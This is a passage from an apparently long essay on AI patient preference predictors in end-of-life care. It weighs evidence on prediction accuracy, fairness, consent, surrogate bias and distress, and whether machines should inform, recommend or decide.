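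Suppose that 35% of patients in the man's condition would refuse further treatment. He left five remarks, each 1.5 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse as from someone who would not. The odds of refusal start at 35 to 65, and each remark multiplies them by 1.5. After one remark the chance that he would refuse is 45%, and after all five it is 80%. His wife could read all five remarks without realising how much they raise that chance together.

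Scattered evidence therefore avoids the dilemma in principle, because the prediction adds something that reading the remarks does not, and the model has not invented it. But the calculation assumes that the remarks are independent. If he made all five in the week after a friend's funeral, they may count for little more than one, and the true figure would be nearer 45% than 80%. Judging whether the remarks are independent requires their dates and circumstances, which Marchegiani says fine-tuning removes. She adds that there is no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's answer to particular messages. A model that kept each remark with its date and source would be much better suited to the task.

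Marchegiani's own proposal, the Patient Preference Retriever, retrieves evidence of a patient's wishes instead of predicting them. A clinician types in a question, such as whether the patient would want to stay alive with severe brain damage. The software searches the patient's messages and records by meaning rather than exact wording, and returns passages word for word, with dates and links to the originals. It sorts the passages into those for and against treatment, and the family and doctors decide how much weight to give them.

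This is easier to check than a prediction, but it still requires interpretation. Marchegiani's sample results for Alice list her registration as an organ donor as a sign that she might refuse life support, and her remark that faith matters to her as a sign that she might want it, but neither inference is safe. The search can also miss things, and it exposes more than a prediction would. A family looking for views on ventilators might discover an affair, or read what a friend had written in confidence. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first.

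### Common opinion in the patient's voice

Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, worried that a fine-tuned model would repeat common opinion in the patient's own phrases, making a generic answer sound personal. There is now some experimental evidence on this, but none of it concerns medical choices.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 studies, they then asked the people and their twins new questions, such as whether they would share a particular article. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer was to the person's, relative to the length of the answer scale. Correlation measures how well the twins captured differences between people, where 0 means not at all and 1 means perfectly.

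| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

All that personal information did not make the twins significantly more accurate than 14 demographic facts did. It improved the correlation, but only to about the strength of the correlation between height and intelligence. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested whether models can reproduce individuals' answers to personality questionnaires, also found that many models stayed close to population averages while their mean error was small. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

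Supporters of personalised prediction cite a more encouraging study, in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model's answers to a social survey matched the participants' own about 85% as well as the participants matched themselves two weeks later. Peng and colleagues object that the data are not public. They also note that the study calculated its correlations across questions for each person, while their own calculated them across people for each question. A model can do well on the first measure by giving popular answers. The man's wife needs to know how he differs from other men in his condition, and the evidence that a model can predict this is weak so far. Marchegiani adds that the interview study put each transcript in the model's prompt, so it provides little evidence about fine-tuning. The twins' poor results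 also provide little evidence about it, since Peng's team did not fine-tune either.

Starke and Jox also argue that a model is not reasoning if it favours or opposes life support depending on how someone words the question. Nobody would accept a relative who did that as a surrogate. Developers can test for this fault by asking the same question in many ways, and a predictor that fails should not be used.

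Their deeper objection would apply even if the model were consistent. They say that respecting a person's autonomy means understanding the reasons behind his preferences and applying those reasons, which requires a shared history and, ultimately, another person. Earp and colleagues think this holds the machine to a higher standard than the family. If a daughter correctly reports what her father said last week, nobody thinks she has failed to respect him because she never learned why he said it.

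That reply works when the father's words fit the situation. When they don't, his reasons can help. A father who refused ventilators because he dreaded dependence might accept one for a few days after an operation, but a father who refused them because he couldn't bear a tube in his throat might not. A language model can give a reason for its prediction, but that reason may not have produced the prediction, so the family should still look for the father's remark that supports it.

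### Wishes that rest on a mistake

A perfect predictor would also reproduce the patient's errors. A healthy man may be sure that he would rather die than live paralysed, then find after a year of paralysis that he is glad to be alive. If he had been unconscious when the decision arose, a model trained on his earlier statements would have predicted that he would choose to die, and by the usual test that prediction would have been correct. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* discusses two critics, Herington and Kluger, who point out that patients are often poor judges of what they will want later, especially when they have expressed their views outside structured planning. It replies that advance directives have the same weakness, and that few people would disregard those.

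The comparison is fair but not wholly reassuring, because someone who discusses a directive with a doctor can learn how people live with paralysis before signing it, whereas nobody corrects the assumptions behind an old email. What a predictor is meant to predict therefore matters. Earp and his co-authors now agree with another critic, Schwan, that it should predict which treatment is consistent with the patient's deeper values, even where the patient would have chosen otherwise. Their example is a patient whose terror of needles would have made him refuse a drug he had good reason to want.

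This lets a predictor correct some mistakes but makes it harder to test. If the model is meant to depart from people's own answers when those answers reflect fear or ignorance, a mismatch could be an error or an improvement, and someone has to decide which. A developer who decided that dread of disability is always a mistake would overrule people who still dreaded it after careful thought.

Some people do change their values, as the studies of unstable preferences suggest. A system may then present outdated values as current, which Ahmad calls the "frozen self" error. Ahmad wants systems to record when a patient expressed each value and to let the patient update it. In the workshops that Sim and colleagues held in Singapore, one participant expected cost to matter at some stages of life but not others, and some wanted a system to record their preferences when they were most lucid. Dates can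 show a family that a statement is old, but not whether the patient still agreed with it when his heart stopped.

### Unequal records

In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. Ahmad, citing studies from 1999 and 2006, attributes this both to historical mistrust of medicine and to cultural differences in what people want at the end of life. A predictor trained on such records cannot separate these two causes. It might predict that a Black patient wants resuscitation only because no doctor had properly discussed the choice with patients like him.

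The simplest remedy would be to require equal rates of do-not-resuscitate recommendations for every group. Suppose, using invented figures, that 400 of 1,000 white patients and 250 of 1,000 Black patients want such an order. A perfect predictor would recommend 400 and 250. If a hospital required 325 for each group, at least 75 white patients would not get an order they wanted, and at least 75 Black patients would get one against their wishes.

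Another remedy is to require equal error rates across groups. For example, in each group, the predictor might identify 70% of the patients who want a do-not-resuscitate order and wrongly recommend one for 10% of those who want resuscitation.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Want an order | 400 | 250 |
| Want resuscitation | 600 | 750 |
| Order correctly recommended | 280 | 175 |
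| Order wrongly recommended | 60 | 75 |
| Share of recommendations that are wrong | 18% | 30% |

The error rates are identical, but a recommendation for a do-not-resuscitate order is much less trustworthy for a Black patient, because fewer Black patients in the example want one. No single measure of fairness is adequate here, as Ahmad says, and several conflict. Ahmad's heavier penalty for wrong do-not-resuscitate recommendations would reduce the 60 and the 75 but would not make the figures in the last row equal.

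Fairness would first require better data. Developers should train and test a predictor on what patients in each group say they want after a proper explanation, because an order in a record may reflect what a doctor assumed or failed to ask. They should publish both kinds of error for each group, including smaller ones such as older Black women, and show how often a recommendation against resuscitation is wrong. Ahmad would let race affect a prediction only through the patient's own values, not through gaps in documentation. That distinction is sensible but hard to draw from records alone. Ahmad expects models built on one patient's data to do much better, though patients with few records would benefit least.

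Families also need a way to challenge the result. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, an interview study of 26 experienced surrogates, participants worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, or that predictors might be biased against minority groups. Even an unbiased prediction of one person's preference may misrepresent a patient who believed that families should decide together, as Ahmad notes about Confucian traditions. Human surrogates and doctors are biased too, so a predictor's errors in each group should be compared with theirs.

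### Predictions as evidence of best interests

Several of these objections assume that the prediction stands in for the patient's own decision. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using it instead in best-interests decisions, which they describe as common in intensive care. They argue that predictors could make these decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, even if impersonal information has no place in substituted judgement. They also see this as a relatively uncontroversial setting for testing how well predictors work.

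The proposal resolves most of the complaint about statistics. A best-interests judgment is already about what would be good for someone in the patient's position, so what similar people value is relevant, and no one has to pretend it is his own view. Refolo and colleagues observe that preferences matter under both standards, because they are often strong evidence of what is good for a person.

But adaptation becomes a bigger problem. If healthy people misjudge life with a disability, a survey of their preferences is a poor guide to what would be good for a disabled patient. A predictor should instead draw on the views of people who have lived with the condition, even though they can't speak for those who died or never regained capacity.

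It may also be hard to limit a prediction's influence on the decision. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* describes a family who believe that their mother is no longer benefiting from treatment, while the predictor estimates that she would want it continued. Because courts put substituted judgment first when it is available, the clinicians might feel bound by the estimate. A hospital that used predictions only for best interests would have to say so plainly in the record. In the interview study, 21 of the 26 surrogates supported predictors, but the other five said they had decided by best interests and would not use one.

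### Helping people state their wishes in time

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues that an advance directive is more than good evidence of what a person wants. Following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, it treats signing one as an act of will by which a person authorises others to carry out a decision. A prediction does not give that authorisation, however accurate it is. A man whose emails make it 95% likely that he would have signed a refusal has still not authorised anyone to withdraw his life support.

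The paper therefore recommends putting at least as much effort into tools for people who still have capacity. The website PREPARE for Your Care helps users explore their values, talk to relatives and write down their wishes. The DiAD app simulates future states of health so that users can record which they would accept. Other systems store directives where hospitals can find them, or prompt doctors to start the conversation.

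Prediction could also help people write advance directives. One proposed algorithm would show a user what share of similar people would choose resuscitation, given a certain chance of survival. A personalised predictor could draft a directive for the user to correct and sign. The user could then reject a wrong guess, which a patient in a coma cannot do.

He might also accept it too readily, as some participants in Singapore may have done. Sharadin raises a related concern that any system developers reward for accuracy can improve its score by making people's preferences easier to predict, much as video recommendations can shift what viewers want to watch. Developers could reduce the risk by asking for the user's own answer before showing him a prediction.

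Starke and Jox would also rather invest in planning conversations, which they say ample evidence supports. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* cites a review that found no evidence that such planning influences decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. The evidence is mixed enough to justify work on both planning and prediction. Better planning tools would reduce the number of patients whose wishes are unknown, but most people still have no directive after decades of encouragement to write one.

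### Consent to being predicted

If the man had signed a form two years ago asking his family to consult a predictor and stating which of his records it could use, the objection about reasons would mostly no longer apply. If he knew and accepted that the predictor would take account of his age, nobody would disrespect him by using it. Earp and colleagues make the same point about people with strong views on how others infer their wishes, who could refuse prediction altogether. Consent also answers part of the argument about acts of will, since choosing how a decision will be made is itself an act of will. But consent would not make each later prediction his own decision unless he had clearly said that his family should follow it.

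The patient's consent covers his own privacy but not that of the friends who wrote to him. Running the model on a hospital's own computers would avoid sharing the messages with outside companies, but someone checking the evidence might still read them.

Consent doesn't answer the other objections. It can't supply evidence the patient never left, or stop a model from presenting common opinion as his own. It doesn't correct his mistaken beliefs about disability or remove the unfairness of unequal records. His consent may also go out of date, and it counts for little unless he knew how often the predictor was wrong and in which direction.

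Many people might agree to the use of a predictor if asked. In a survey of 1,169 people that Refolo and colleagues describe, 78.9% said they would want a predictor to help if a car accident left them without capacity, and 15.2% said they would not. Supporters answered on the assumption that the predictor would make surrogates more accurate. Most of them wanted their family to receive the prediction, and only 7% of all respondents wanted doctors to follow it over the family's objection.

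But many people who never wrote down their wishes would never sign a consent form either. For them, Earp and colleagues list four options: ask the surrogate for permission, use only public information, go ahead without consent, or do without a prediction. They leave the choice to existing law and ethics. Asking the surrogate seems the most defensible, because she can consider whether the patient would have minded. The 61-year-old man never signed anything, so his wife could agree to a search of his emails if she thought he would have accepted it. Her permission would make the search more legitimate, but she would still need to weigh the results as evidence rather than treat them as his instructions.

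## Deciding whether someone close to the patient should carry the responsibility

The wife of the 61-year-old man can weigh a prediction as evidence only if the decision is hers to make. The law gives her that decision in Utah but not in England, so it does not settle whether she ought to have it. The question is difficult partly because people who call her "responsible" may mean that she makes the choice, that she answers for it to her son or a court, or that she lives with it and still wonders years later whether her husband would have woken.

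Making the choice, answering for it and living with it do not always fall to the same person. In England the consultant makes the choice and answers for it, but the patient's wife has to live with it too. A relative who signs a form after the doctors have in effect decided may feel answerable for a choice she hardly made.

A hospital can take the decision away from someone close to the patient. It can also have others share the duty to answer for it, though not a machine, if Moor is right. But nobody else can live with the death for her. Anyone who argues for giving the decision to a machine therefore has to show that the machine would choose better than she would, or that she would find it easier to live with a choice she had not made.

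### Why someone close should decide

Buchanan and Brock (1989), in *Deciding for Others*, set out a general theory of decisions for patients who lack capacity. Hubbard and Greenblum (2020), in *Surrogates and Artificial Intelligence*, draw two arguments from it for letting the family decide, but reject both. The first is that relatives usually know the patient's values better, and care more about his good, than anyone else does. The second is that everybody has a strong interest in intimate relationships, which gives outsiders a reason not to overrule a family. Brock (1996), in *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates*, adds that these grounds need clarifying when people dispute who should decide or what the surrogate has decided.

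Relatives' knowledge of the patient is a weaker reason to give them the decision than it seems. They predict the patient's treatment choices correctly only about 68% of the time. On GeriPal (2024), a podcast about geriatrics and palliative care, David Wendler said there was good evidence that people who know the patient more intimately predict worse. The philosopher Daniel Brudney, whom Hubbard and Greenblum quote, holds that a surrogate gets the decision because she knows more about the patient than anyone else present. He thinks that without this advantage there might not be enough reason to let her decide.

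But Brudney also has a broader idea of what a surrogate needs to know. On the podcast, the bioethicist Jenny Blumenthal-Barby explained it using Brudney's example of a fiercely independent man who always wanted to be out on his Harley. His family may have no idea what he would say about dialysis, but they can still ask which course fits the sort of person he was. Researchers who score surrogates on yes-or-no questions about treatment do not measure this kind of knowledge, so nobody can say how well relatives judge what fits the patient.

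A patient may also want his wife to decide because he trusts her, whether or not she could predict his choices. Eric Widera, one of the podcast's hosts, recalled research by the ethicist Daniel Sulmasy on what people want from a surrogate. A few wanted their own preferences followed exactly and a few wanted only what was best for them, but most wanted a mix. If that is right, a wife who departs somewhat from what her husband once said may be doing what he wanted, though researchers would record her choice as an error. A predictor could allow for this only if it also estimated how much leeway he wanted to give her, as Earp and colleagues have proposed.

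Her own stake in the outcome less clearly qualifies her to decide. It gives her good reason to pay attention, and Widera valued surrogates partly because they come from outside the hospital, which gains or loses revenue from the treatment. But her stake can distort her judgement. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that loving surrogates are reluctant to let a patient die even when they know he would want to, while an inheritance or the cost of care can push others towards ending treatment.

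The remaining reason to give the decision to someone close to the patient is that it may be good for a person to have someone who cares about him make it and give reasons for it. Suppose two men in the same condition die on the same day after doctors withdraw the same treatment. One man's wife talked it through with the doctors and can tell their son why she agreed. For the other man, a program's output triggered the withdrawal. Neither man felt any difference, so how the decision was made matters only if they would have cared about it beforehand or if it matters to the people they left behind. Many people probably would care, much as they care who will bring up their children if they die.

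Camillo Lamanna and Lauren Byrne, who proposed an "autonomy algorithm" for such decisions in 2018, thought for this kind of reason that routinely deferring to it would be dehumanising. Hubbard and Greenblum reply that a relative who no longer makes the decision can still deliberate, just as a cousin can when the law prefers a spouse. They add that even if the process loses something human, a more faithful account of the patient's values is worth that loss. The first reply is sound but misses the point, because the worry is about how the patient is treated, not his wife's abilities. The second depends on whether the algorithm would be more faithful.

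### Relatives' own values

The best evidence against leaving the decision to relatives comes from experiments on whose values they apply. In *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,466 American adults online. Each read three stories about an 85-year-old who was unconscious after a sudden illness such as a heart attack, and said whether the patient's spouse should choose life-extending treatment or comfort care. Treatment could prolong the patient's life but not cure an underlying disability. The patient had dementia in one story, was permanently bedridden but of sound mind in another, and had both disabilities in the third. The researchers randomly varied whether the patient had written an advance directive and what it requested.

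Overall, 65% of respondents chose life-extending treatment for the bedridden patient with a sound mind, compared with 32% for the patient with dementia alone and 35% for the patient who was bedridden and had dementia. Directives narrowed the difference but did not remove it. The table gives the share of respondents who followed the directive when there was one.

| What the directive requested | Patient with a sound mind, bedridden | Patient with dementia |
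|---|---|---|
| Life-extending treatment | 92.2% | 72.5% |
| Comfort care | 76.9% | 90.8% |

More than a quarter of respondents would have overridden a dementia patient's request for treatment and let the patient die, and almost a quarter would have treated a bedridden patient who had asked only for comfort. They seem to have leaned towards their own view of whether such a life was worth prolonging.

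Respondents' own wishes had an even larger effect when the patient's preference was unknown. NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* (2024), a summary of the study, compares respondents who wanted only comfort care for themselves with those who wanted their own lives extended even with a disability. For patients with dementia, 11% of the first group and 51% of the second chose life-extending treatment; for patients without dementia, 49% and 92% did. Respondents who had known someone with dementia were also less likely to follow a dementia patient's request for treatment (47%, compared with 74% of the others).

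*Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a larger study that Nicholas has since led. The nearly 6,000 participants endorsed life-sustaining treatment in 21.5% of cases when the patient had dementia and 39.8% when the patient did not. Even when a directive requested the treatment, support was 18.6 percentage points lower for patients with dementia.

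The respondents were judging invented patients rather than making real decisions. The stories in the larger study did not state the patient's chance of survival or how severe the dementia was, so some respondents may have assumed a worse outlook than others did. Some may also have doubted that a patient who asked for treatment while healthy had dementia in mind. But neither explanation accounts for the gap between 11% and 51%, because both groups read the same kinds of story and differed in what they wanted for themselves.

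Choosing a different relative may not help much. Baum, Gallo and colleagues (2021) studied real decisions made for older people with impaired thinking in *Does it Matter Who Decides?*. According to Nicholas and colleagues, who build on that work, outcomes were similar whether spouses, children or a mixture of relatives decided. A patient could do better by appointing someone who shares his attitude to treatment.

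A machine might have the same problem. If developers trained it on hospital records of patients with dementia, it would learn from decisions in which relatives had gone against the patient's wishes, and its predictions of what a patient wanted would reflect the relatives' bias.

### Whether an algorithm should overrule the family

Hubbard and Greenblum think the evidence against relatives is strong enough to justify taking the decision away from them. Their proposal covers adults who once had capacity, never appointed an agent, left no directive specifying the treatment they wanted, and left enough data for an algorithm to infer their values. They argue that the algorithm should have sole authority for these patients. Patients could opt out beforehand, and relatives who disagreed with the result would have to produce evidence.

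Hubbard and Greenblum argue that the reasons for giving the decision to a relative now favour an algorithm. They take the main reason to be that a relative is best placed to choose what the patient would have chosen. To do that, she must know him better than anyone else and act on his preferences instead of her own. They expect that an algorithm would predict his preferences more accurately. It would also have no wishes of its own to confuse with his, and no depression or anxiety to distort its output.

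The 61-year-old man would meet all the conditions if he left enough emails and posts. His wife would then lose the authority that Utah law gives her, unless she could show that the prediction was wrong.

Their evidence for the algorithm's accuracy is indirect. In one study, software needed about 300 of a person's Facebook "likes" to judge his personality better than his spouse could, 150 to do better than his family and 70 to do better than his friends. Another study linked personality to end-of-life preferences among men with prostate cancer. But the connection between the software's estimate and those preferences may be weaker than either link alone. If the estimate has a correlation of 0.6 with a man's personality, his personality has a correlation of 0.2 with his wish for life support, and nothing else connects them, the estimate's correlation with his wish is only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The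 later Swiss test is better evidence because its models were more accurate than participants' own partners, but even the best model was wrong about 30% of the time.

An algorithm has no selfish motives, but it may still fail to serve the patient. Hubbard and Greenblum themselves warn that a profit-making developer could bias it towards expensive treatment, and they want regulators and independent auditors to check for this. Wendler, who has worked on preference predictors for about 20 years, called such manipulation his biggest worry. He imagined a hospital whose tool predicts that incapacitated patients all want lucrative back surgery and none want a long stay on a ventilator. A biased algorithm could affect thousands of patients before anyone noticed, whereas a biased wife affects one patient, and the doctors who talk to her may notice.

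Hubbard and Greenblum's answer to the argument from intimate relationships is the weakest part of their case. They say that if family ties were valuable enough to justify setting aside the algorithm, they would also justify setting aside a patient's own choice, which is absurd. But the algorithm only predicts what the patient would choose, so one can consistently hold that a wife must never overrule her husband's known refusal and also that she may overrule an estimate, with a 30% chance of error, that he would have refused.

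They also point out that families have survived losing power before. The state now requires children to learn basic mathematics, and women have the main say over whether they give birth. This is a good reason not to treat every family power as sacred. But those changes gave decisions either to the person most affected or to a government that citizens can vote out, and an algorithm is neither, however closely it imitates the patient.

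If a relative's only claim to decide is that she knows the patient best, a more accurate predictor could defeat that claim. Teva Brender, a hospital doctor who spoke on the podcast, often sees estranged relatives having to decide for veterans they hardly know. A brother who has not spoken to the patient in 20 years has a place in the legal order of decision-makers, but he knows little about the patient and perhaps has no claim to his trust. A predictor that had passed realistic tests should count for much more against this brother's judgment than against that of the 61-year-old man's wife.

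Before giving the algorithm sole authority, Hubbard and Greenblum want clinical trials and a long period in which relatives use it as part of a shared decision. That interim stage is considerably easier to defend than sole authority.

### What relatives live with afterwards

Making the decision may harm even a wife who chooses well. Wendler, who reviewed this research with Annette Rid in 2011, said on the podcast that by some estimates a quarter to a third of surrogates have symptoms of post-traumatic stress. He recalled one who remembered a doctor coming into the intensive care unit and asking whether they wanted to kill their dad. The doctor may not have put it so brutally, but that was how the surrogate heard it. Brender added that relatives also agonise over many smaller decisions, such as whether to give antibiotics.

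In *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) followed 227 relatives of patients in two Shanghai hospitals. Illness or injury had severely impaired the patients' consciousness for at least four weeks, and only four patients had any advance care plan. The relatives answered questionnaires one, three and six months after the patients' consciousness was first impaired.

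| Relatives with | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong regret about a decision | 54 | 80 | 42 |
| Anxiety symptoms | 220 | 168 | 131 |
| Depressive symptoms | 202 | 145 | 93 |

Relatives' anxiety and depression eased steadily, while their regret rose before it fell. Relatives with strong regret at one month tended to be more anxious and depressed at three months, and those who were more anxious and depressed at one month tended to have more regret at three. Between three and six months, only anxiety predicted later regret. This suggests that hospitals should support relatives' mental health for months, not only on the day of the decision.

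The study does not show that deciding made these people ill. Almost all of them were anxious at one month, but fewer than a quarter strongly regretted a decision, so much of their distress probably came from having someone they loved in that condition. Every participant had acted as a surrogate, so to measure the harm of deciding, researchers would need to compare them with relatives in a similar situation where somebody else decided.

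### French and American parents

Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009), in *Tragic Choices*, came close to that comparison. They analysed interviews with nine American and ten French parents whose babies had died in intensive care after a decision to limit life support. The American parents had made that decision themselves, while in France the doctors had made it and assumed the parents' consent. The researchers contacted the parents two to three months after the death.

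The American parents often spoke of guilt. Sharon, as the researchers called her, said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." Bridget kept asking herself "what if". None of the French parents mentioned guilt, and they generally expressed less distress. Nora, whose doctors had decided for her son, said she had never blamed herself.

Few parents in either country simply wanted the arrangement they had, or its opposite. Bridget wished she did not have to live with the decision, but she was also angry that doctors had operated on her baby without asking her. Denise, in France, preferred the doctors to decide but thought they should not be the only ones to say stop. Parents in both countries plainly wanted information. French parents used it to satisfy themselves that the doctors had decided properly.

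Nineteen interviews cannot isolate the effect of choosing. Botti and colleagues point out that the American parents saw more changes of staff, and that the two cultures may differ in how much people trust doctors. The American parents' freedom to choose also existed partly in name only, because doctors often offered withdrawal only when a baby was already close to death.

The researchers therefore ran three experiments with students, mostly undergraduates, at Cornell University. The students imagined being the parents of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator after a brain haemorrhage. If treatment continued, she had a 40% chance of dying and would have crippling brain damage if she lived. If it stopped, she would certainly die. Some students made the choice themselves, and others read that the doctors had made it. All then rated feelings such as distress and guilt from 1 to 9, with 9 the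 worst.

| Version of the story | Student chose | Doctors chose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors explained both options, then withdrew treatment | 7.35 | 6.61 |
| Doctors withdrew treatment without mentioning the alternative | – | 7.53 |
| Doctors explained both options, then continued treatment | 6.97 | 6.25 |
| Doctors explained both options, without calling either one the only course | 7.42 | 6.40 |
| Doctors said there was nothing else to be done but withdraw treatment | 6.81 | 6.89 |

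The first two rows come from one experiment and the last two from another. When students knew the options, choosing made them feel worse by 0.7 to 1.0 points. The difference was modest, but it appeared in all three experiments, and because students were assigned at random, it cannot come from French culture or better nursing. Self-doubt does not explain it either, since the choosers in the first experiment were more confident than the others that the best decision had been made.

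They also hated having to choose, rating the experience 1.6 out of 9. Yet when asked how much they would rather the doctors had decided, they averaged only 2.7. Students whose doctors had decided were more willing to swap, averaging 4.8. So people who find a choice painful may still want to keep it, and a hospital that takes it from them for their own good could be making a mistake.

Students who did not make the choice felt better than those who did if the doctors had told them about the alternative, but just as bad if they had heard of only one option. The students were only imagining how they would react, and the patient was a baby, who had no past wishes to honour. Deciding might be easier for a wife who knows what her husband wanted than for a parent deciding for a baby. If so, the results overstate the emotional burden of deciding for an adult whose wishes are clear, though not for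 one who never discussed them.

### Handing a tragic choice to a machine

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, makes the best case for using machines to relieve people of such decisions, though he does not claim that machines would choose better. He defines a tragic choice as a conflict between obligations or values that no decision can reconcile, so whoever decides must sacrifice one of them. The sacrificed obligation does not entirely disappear. Danaher, following the philosopher Bernard Williams, compares this to giving up a summer in New York for a holiday in Aruba; a person may enjoy Aruba and still regret missing New York.

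In his account, people cope by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by letting somebody else decide, or by deciding and bearing the consequences. Self-deception tends to break down. People who always leave hard choices to others may lose the ability to make them, and those who make them can suffer a great deal, especially if others blame them for an outcome that had no good alternative.

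Letting another person decide also moves the burden onto that person. Danaher gives the example of people who review disturbing posts for social media companies. They spare everyone else the sight but often suffer for it. As far as anyone knows, a machine does not suffer, so delegating to it could bring the same relief with less harm, provided people accept that nobody need take responsibility for how it resolved the conflict. Danaher thinks a few such responsibility gaps are worth having, though most writers want to close them. He limits the claim to tragic choices and to reliable systems that take the conflicting values into account.

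A laboratory experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) gives some support for the psychological relief that Danaher values. It suggests that decision-makers can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. Feier and colleagues see a danger in this because it gives people a stronger incentive to delegate morally sensitive decisions. A hospital could be tempted to hand over decisions that its staff ought to face.

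An obvious objection is that somebody still chooses to use the machine. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that managers who let a program divide a hospital's budget remain as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even when the result is painful. Two farmers who cannot agree how to divide a field may sensibly go to an arbitrator, and neither is to blame for what the arbitrator decides.

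That reply works for farmers and perhaps for budgets, but it is less convincing for the man's wife. If she asks a machine to decide, she may later think she left her husband to a computer when he needed her. If the hospital makes the machine's decision compulsory, it spares her that thought, but she loses a choice she may have wanted to keep.

Another objection is that using a machine can make a tragic choice more painful by making the trade-off explicit. Before a program can decide about life support, someone may have to specify how much a year of total dependence counts against a small chance of recovery. A doctor and a family can leave that vague. Danaher concedes the point but says designers can build systems that weigh values without showing how, and that this may sometimes be an advantage.

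That answer concedes too much for life support. The students who heard nothing about the alternative felt no better than those who chose, and the French parents relied on information to accept what the doctors had done. Withholding the reasons would probably remove much of the relief that justified using the machine. It would also leave the son without an answer when he asks why his father died.

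Danaher's argument applies most clearly when officials must divide too few ventilators among strangers, where no one has a special claim to decide. It applies less clearly to a wife who knows that her husband would have refused treatment. She may be heartbroken, but she is carrying out his wish rather than choosing between his life and his comfort herself. If his wishes are unknown, someone does have to make that choice, but a machine could make it only by ranking basic values for him, which is close to what Moor wanted to keep computers from doing.

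### Whether relief needs a machine

A doctor can relieve a relative of much of the choice by recommending what to do. In the last of the three experiments, students who had to choose felt no worse than the others once the doctors had said that withdrawing treatment was the only option. Botti and colleagues infer that the students then felt less like the cause of Julie's death.

The result is less encouraging than it first appears. The choosers' score fell by 0.61 points, but the score of those whose doctors decided rose by 0.49, so almost half of the narrowing came from the second group feeling worse. The doctors' words were also unusually strong. A doctor can honestly use them about a patient with no chance of recovery, but not about the man of 61 if his test results leave the outlook uncertain. A doctor could truthfully make a more modest recommendation in his case, such as "from what you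 have told us about him, we think he would want us to stop", though it might do less to ease the relative's guilt.

Relatives seem to want help with these decisions. Yamamoto (2025), in *Families' Experiences of Surrogate Decision-Making and Challenges of Shared Decision-Making*, surveyed 60 people in Japan who had made a serious treatment decision for someone else. They rated the emotional burden at 7.9 out of 10 on average. Asked how they would prefer to decide, 26 wanted an equal say with the doctor, 16 wanted to decide after hearing the doctor's opinion, and 15 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing theirs. Only one wanted to decide alone, and two wanted to leave the decision entirely to the doctor. Those who understood more of the treatments tended to report less stress, but being calmer may have helped them understand more.

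Sharing the decision does not reliably prevent regret. In Shanghai, 193 of the 227 relatives had decided together with doctors and family, and regret was still common three months later. A doctor who recommends withdrawal also takes on part of the burden, as Danaher could point out, but doctors are trained for it, have colleagues to share it with, and can explain themselves to the family. If the work harms them, hospitals should support them better before looking for a machine to replace them.

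A prediction might still help a relative who has a doctor's support. Wendler described to Kusterbeck how this could work. A clinician would tell the surrogate that the tool predicts the patient would not want dialysis, and that the team plans to follow the prediction unless she has reason to think otherwise. If she is confident that he would want dialysis, she can say so and they will treat him. If she isn't, she can rely on the tool "instead of feeling completely responsible for the decision".

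Blumenthal-Barby feared that giving families a prediction could make things worse. A daughter who hears that a program predicts her mother would want treatment will ask why, and if nobody can tell her, she will have something else to struggle with. Brender wondered whether a model that was right 75% of the time and could explain its predictions might help more than a perfect one that could not. Wendler noted that people accept "I just know him" from a wife without asking for her evidence. He agreed that only a trial could show whether predictions ease the burden or add to it.

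A simple calculation suggests that the effect would depend on whether the prediction confirmed what the relative already thought. It assumes that relatives are right about 70% of patients, that a predictor is right about either 70% or 85%, and that their errors are unrelated.

| In 100 families | Predictor right 70% of the time | Predictor right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Relative and predictor agree | 58 | 64 |
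| Both are right, when they agree | 84% | 93% |
| Relative and predictor disagree | 42 | 36 |
| Predictor is right, when they disagree | 50% | 71% |

When the relative and the predictor agree, she has good reason to feel reassured. But if the predictor is no better than she is, she can conclude from a disagreement only that one of them is wrong. About four families in ten would face such a disagreement, though fewer would in practice, because some patients are easy for both to predict and others are hard for both. The better predictor should change some relatives' minds, but it would still be wrong in 29% of the disagreements.

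A wife might believe her husband would want the doctors to stop life support, while the program puts the chance that he would want to continue at 70%. If she overruled the program, she might remember that figure for the rest of her life, and her son could find it in the hospital record. If she followed the program against her own judgement, she might feel that she had failed to speak up for her husband.

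Doctors should ask the patient's wife whether she wants a machine's prediction before they run one, and tell her how often such predictions are wrong. They should also ask her directly how much of the decision she wants to make. If she knew her husband well and he would have trusted her, she has a strong claim to decide, but she doesn't have to do it alone. If she finds deciding unbearable, she can ask the consultant to decide based on what she has told him about her husband, and he can explain the decision to her son.

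## Choosing whether the machine informs, recommends or decides

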